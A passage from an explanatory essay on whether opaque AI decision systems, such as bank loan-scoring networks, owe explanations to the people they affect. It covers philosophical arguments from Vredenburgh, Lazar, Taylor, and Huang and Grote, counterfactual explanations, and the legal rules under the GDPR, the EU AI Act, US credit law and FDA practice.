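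1,000 × 0.55³ + 9,000 × 0.05³ ≈ 168

and nearly all of them are badly dressed. The shared psychology that makes people more predictable, as Hill says, also makes them repeat each other's mistakes.

| Who decides at the three banks | People whom all three wrongly refuse |
|---|---|
| Officers with unrelated mistakes | 10 |
| Officers with a shared prejudice | 168 |
| The same network | 1,000 |

Each bank makes 1,000 mistakes in every row. The shared network does more harm because the same people suffer every bank's mistakes and have no other bank to turn to. Banks that trained separate networks on different records would fall somewhere in between.

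Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people, such as supreme court judges, also decide for millions, and that the standard should depend on the stakes, whoever decides. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't excuse the bank. If one network replaces 500 loan officers, it affects as many customers as all 500 did, so the bank should examine it much more closely than it examined any one of them.

A network's mistakes are also easier to correct. If the bank finds that its network penalises freelancers, it can replace the network in every branch overnight. Retraining 500 officers with the same bias would take longer, and some would keep their prejudices. The bank would still have to test the new network from scratch.

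### Running the same case twice

The second bank can find out whether being freelance counted against Ana by changing "freelance" to "employed" in her file and running the network again. If her score rises from 0.73 to 0.84, she would have got the loan as an employee. Stewart thinks people refused a loan should be able to run such tests themselves, which wouldn't require the bank to reveal how its network works.

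Nobody can do this with the officer, who would remember Ana. Researchers could instead send many officers pairs of made-up files that differ only in type of employment. If officers approved 60% of employees and 50% of freelancers, the researchers would need about 385 files of each kind to detect the difference reliably, by the formula used for Hinton's surgeon. Even then, they would know only how officers treat freelancers in general, not why one officer refused Ana.

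Changing one input at a time can also mislead. If the network uses postcode, shopping habits and first name as substitutes for ethnicity, changing any one of them may barely move the score. To see the effect, the bank would have to suspect that the three were connected and change them together.

The bank can also run its network on a million old applications and compare how it treats different groups, which no officer could do in a career. Those records don't show whether people like Ana would have repaid, because the bank never lent to them. To find out, the bank would have to approve some applicants the network rejects and see whether they repay.

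## When is an explanation owed even if the system is accurate?

Suppose the second bank lends to some of the people its network rejects and finds that nobody could improve on the network's scores. Of the applicants who score 0.73, exactly 73% repay, and nothing the bank could have known in advance would have shown which ones. The bank has as good a performance record as Hinton or London could ask for, but Ana still doesn't know why she scored 0.73 or what would raise her score to 0.80.

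Even if Ana's score is accurate, the bank may still owe her reasons for turning her down, because the score alone doesn't settle whether to lend. Suppose the bank makes £1,000 when a borrower repays and loses £4,000 when one defaults. It breaks even at a score of 0.80, since 0.8 × 1,000 = 0.2 × 4,000. On borrowers like Ana it would lose an average of £350 (0.73 × 1,000 − 0.27 × 4,000). If the government covered half the bank's losses to help small businesses, the bank would make an average of £190 on these borrowers (0.73 × 1,000 − 0.27 × 2,000) and would approve her. Her score is the same in both cases, but people chose the rule that turns it into a refusal, and Ana may want to know their reasons.

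### Planning around a decision and contesting it

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need reasons to be given to them so they can look after their own interests. She starts with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which police arrest Josef K. and never tell him the charge. He can't defend himself, and he couldn't have avoided arrest by obeying rules he didn't know. She says he lacks informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to have a say in the rules, plan around them, and get mistakes corrected.

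The right she defends applies to powerful institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, including private ones that control important goods such as credit. Honoring it also has to be affordable, so she doesn't require the bank to explain how the network arrived at 0.73. The bank would have to state its rules in general terms, give its reasons for them, and tell people what usually helps borrowers repay. People who couldn't use this information on their own would get free help from an expert, much as welfare claimants get help from a caseworker.

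Knowing a system's general rules can be enough to expose a mistake. Australia's government used a program, later known as Robodebt, to find people it had overpaid in benefits. The program spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. A fruit picker who earned $26,000 in six months and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those with no work. Once the public knew the method, Vredenburgh says, people could challenge their debts without learning how the program had handled their own case.

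The reasons for a rule also matter. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs that required personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and Vredenburgh argues that they would need to know why the employer thinks the test is relevant before they could tell that something was wrong.

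Robodebt made many mistakes, and Behm suspected that the employers had made one, so both cases mainly show why people need reasons when a system may be wrong. If the scores were perfect, Ana would have no mistaken prediction to correct, but she could still use an explanation to plan. A score of 0.73 describes her chances in her current situation. If she knew that irregular income was the problem, she could look for a client on a monthly contract.

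A loan applicant could also object to the rule itself. Even if her browsing history makes the scores slightly more accurate, she might think a lender should not use it, just as courts exclude some evidence that bears on whether the defendant is guilty. She can't learn from an accuracy test whether the bank uses her browsing history.

### Explaining power to the people under it

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that explanations are owed mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person a decision affects. Seth Lazar's concern is with systems that help to govern people, such as those that decide who gets a visa or which posts stay online. For him, using power wisely isn't enough. The people who hold it must also follow proper procedures and have a right to it, which in a democracy comes from the citizens. His argument goes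 roughly like this:

1. Power over others is acceptable only if the right people use it in the right way.
2. Citizens can't authorise power or hold anyone to account for it unless they can find out whether this is so.
3. To find out, they need to know how decisions are made and who makes them.
4. So those who govern with an opaque system must be able to explain its decisions to a reasonably competent citizen.

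To support the second premise, Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to choose 100 residents at random as litter wardens. The computer notifies them in secret and keeps no record. The next day, a stranger who claims to be a warden but can't prove it orders you to pick up some litter. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the wardens any authority, even though the stranger is telling the truth.

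London's case for accuracy seems to count against requiring an explanation from an accurate system, since most patients would choose a treatment that works over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that the same reasoning would justify a wise dictator. He also thinks medicine is unusual, because researchers can test treatments in trials, and patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, who want the same thing they do. A defendant awaiting trial can't assume that the state wants what he wants. If a judge jails him because a program predicts another arrest, nobody will find out whether he would have been arrested if released.

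That last point is about whether anyone can know the system is accurate. Lazar's argument about dictators is the one that would still apply to a perfect system, but it doesn't fit every opaque system. An elected parliament could debate whether to use one, publish its rules and test results, name the official in charge, and keep the power to switch it off. Nobody would know what the network had learned, but citizens would have far more control than they have over a dictator.

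Lazar accepts much of this. He says citizens don't need detailed explanations of how a model works, and he mostly wants them to know which rules and data it uses, whether it treats similar cases alike, and who is responsible. He adds only that a community is less self-governing when it can't understand the reasons for what is done in its name, and he compares such a community to a person who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. People might accept that loss for a system that saved many lives.

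### Would an appeal be better than an explanation?

Someone who cares mainly about results could offer Ana a second opinion instead of reasons. Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* that the explanations people want from automated systems are difficult or even impossible to get, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes.

Having a human review every refusal can correct more mistakes than sending out explanations. Suppose a bank's network wrongly refuses loans to 1,000 people, and a human reviewer who sees their files would reverse 80% of those refusals. If the bank sends out explanations and 30% of these people realise that something is wrong and appeal, the reviewer will correct 240 refusals. If the reviewer checks every refusal without waiting for an appeal, 800 people will get their loans without having to understand the decision. However, the bank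 would have to pay for many more reviews, and the reviewer might also approve some people who won't repay.

Ana's form had no box for maternity leave, so a reviewer who works only from the file would probably reach the same answer. A good reviewer would ask about the gap in her earnings, but otherwise Ana can explain the gap only if she knows it counted against her. An appeal also doesn't help her plan if the reviewer just confirms the refusal. Someone still has to check that the reviewer is accurate and independent of the bank.

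### "You would have got the loan with £5,000 more income"

A counterfactual explanation tells someone how the output would have changed if their details had been different. To find one for a refused loan application, a program tries altered versions of the application and looks for the smallest change that would get it approved. The program needs only the network's outputs, so a bank can produce such explanations easily without understanding the network.

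Which change is smallest depends on how the program measures it. Suppose Ana would have got the loan with either £5,000 more income or £2,000 less debt. One common approach is to divide each change by how much that figure typically varies between people. If incomes vary by about £20,000 and debts by about £5,000, the results are 0.25 and 0.4, so the program will recommend earning more. If the bank compares her only with other freelancers, whose incomes vary by £10,000, the income result rises to 0.5 and the program will recommend paying off debt, even though either change would have got her the loan.

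Neither is necessarily good advice. If Ana takes a second job to earn the extra £5,000, she may have less time for translation, and her short history in the new job may lower her score. The advice also goes out of date if the bank retrains the network or raises its cut-off. Closing an unused credit card might raise her score without making her any more likely to repay. Vredenburgh therefore prefers to tell people what causes borrowers in general to repay, although that might not tell Ana how to get approved by this bank's network.

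Huang and Grote ask whether counterfactuals also help people contest a decision, by which they mean having information that justifies a demand to revoke or at least review it. They are pessimistic, and use three examples to explain why.

- **Discrimination.** An employer rejects Kenji. He would have got the job with another year's experience, and also if he had been white. The first change may be smaller, but only the second gives him grounds to complain, and the employer has every reason to tell him about the first.
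- **An unusual case.** A hospital's model says Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and that he wouldn't be if he weren't vegan. Vegans often get too little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. He has to know this himself to see that the prediction is probably wrong.
- **Bad data.** A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded her debts incorrectly. A counterfactual would reveal this only if it happened to mention her debts. The bank could find the error more easily by showing her the record and asking whether it was right.

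Yaojun and Aisha object to mistakes, but Kenji's complaint would stand even if the employer's predictions were perfectly accurate. Accuracy therefore removes some grounds for contesting a decision, but not all.

Checking for discrimination takes many counterfactuals. A woman who isn't white might find that changing only her race or only her sex wouldn't have got her an interview, but changing both would. With five characteristics that an employer must not use, each with one alternative, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

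Huang and Grote, like Stewart, want people to be able to put their own questions to the system, but with help from a caseworker who knows the law and the model. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone who asked enough could reconstruct the model or work out private information about other people. Their proposal seems better than letting the employer choose which counterfactual to reveal. But Huang and Grote haven't tested it, and they acknowledge that caseworkers cost money and that people may not know what to ask. Behm, for example, knew he had bipolar disorder but may not have realised it was relevant to the test.

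### Where the law requires reasons

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on what this information must include. The regulation also lets people contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

The case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract that, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), cost just 10 euros a month. She had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough.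 The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, a kind of counterfactual explanation. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that if the agency thinks the information includes a trade secret, it must tell an authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

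A lender with an opaque network could probably meet much of this standard. It can list the data it used and test how changes to that data affect the score. It would have more trouble showing that a summary of the network's "principles" describes what the network does.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including credit scoring. It applies when a decision seriously affects someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. The Act's original timetable started this right on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that July postponed the main rules for these systems to 2 December 2027, so the right may have little practical effect until then.

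Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants to the specific, principal reasons, and a lender can't simply say that their score was too low. But the official commentary allows the lender to name a factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. A letter could cite "length of employment", for example, without saying how long would have been enough.

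### Where the law relies on performance

American law treats medical devices differently. To approve a high-risk device, the Food and Drug Administration needs reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, and the manufacturer doesn't have to explain each output to the patient. In 2018, the agency allowed the sale of IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. The agency relied on a study of 900 patients at ten clinics, in which the program correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without. Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. That often requires much less evidence than London's prospective trials.

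This difference roughly follows Lazar's distinction. Researchers can check whether a patient has eye disease, and the patient and the clinic both want the right answer. Ana and her bank have conflicting interests, and the bank doesn't normally find out whether the people it refuses would have repaid. But the rules also apply at different stages. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a device, while credit law applies each time a lender refuses someone. A country could sensibly require both kinds of evidence for the same system.

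Under US medical law, an explanation can sometimes take the place of FDA review. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors doesn't count as a medical device if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. The exemption is based on the assumption that doctors who can see the reasons will catch the mistakes, but most of the clinicians Jabbour and colleagues studied did not catch a faulty model's mistakes, even when heat maps showed what it had relied on.
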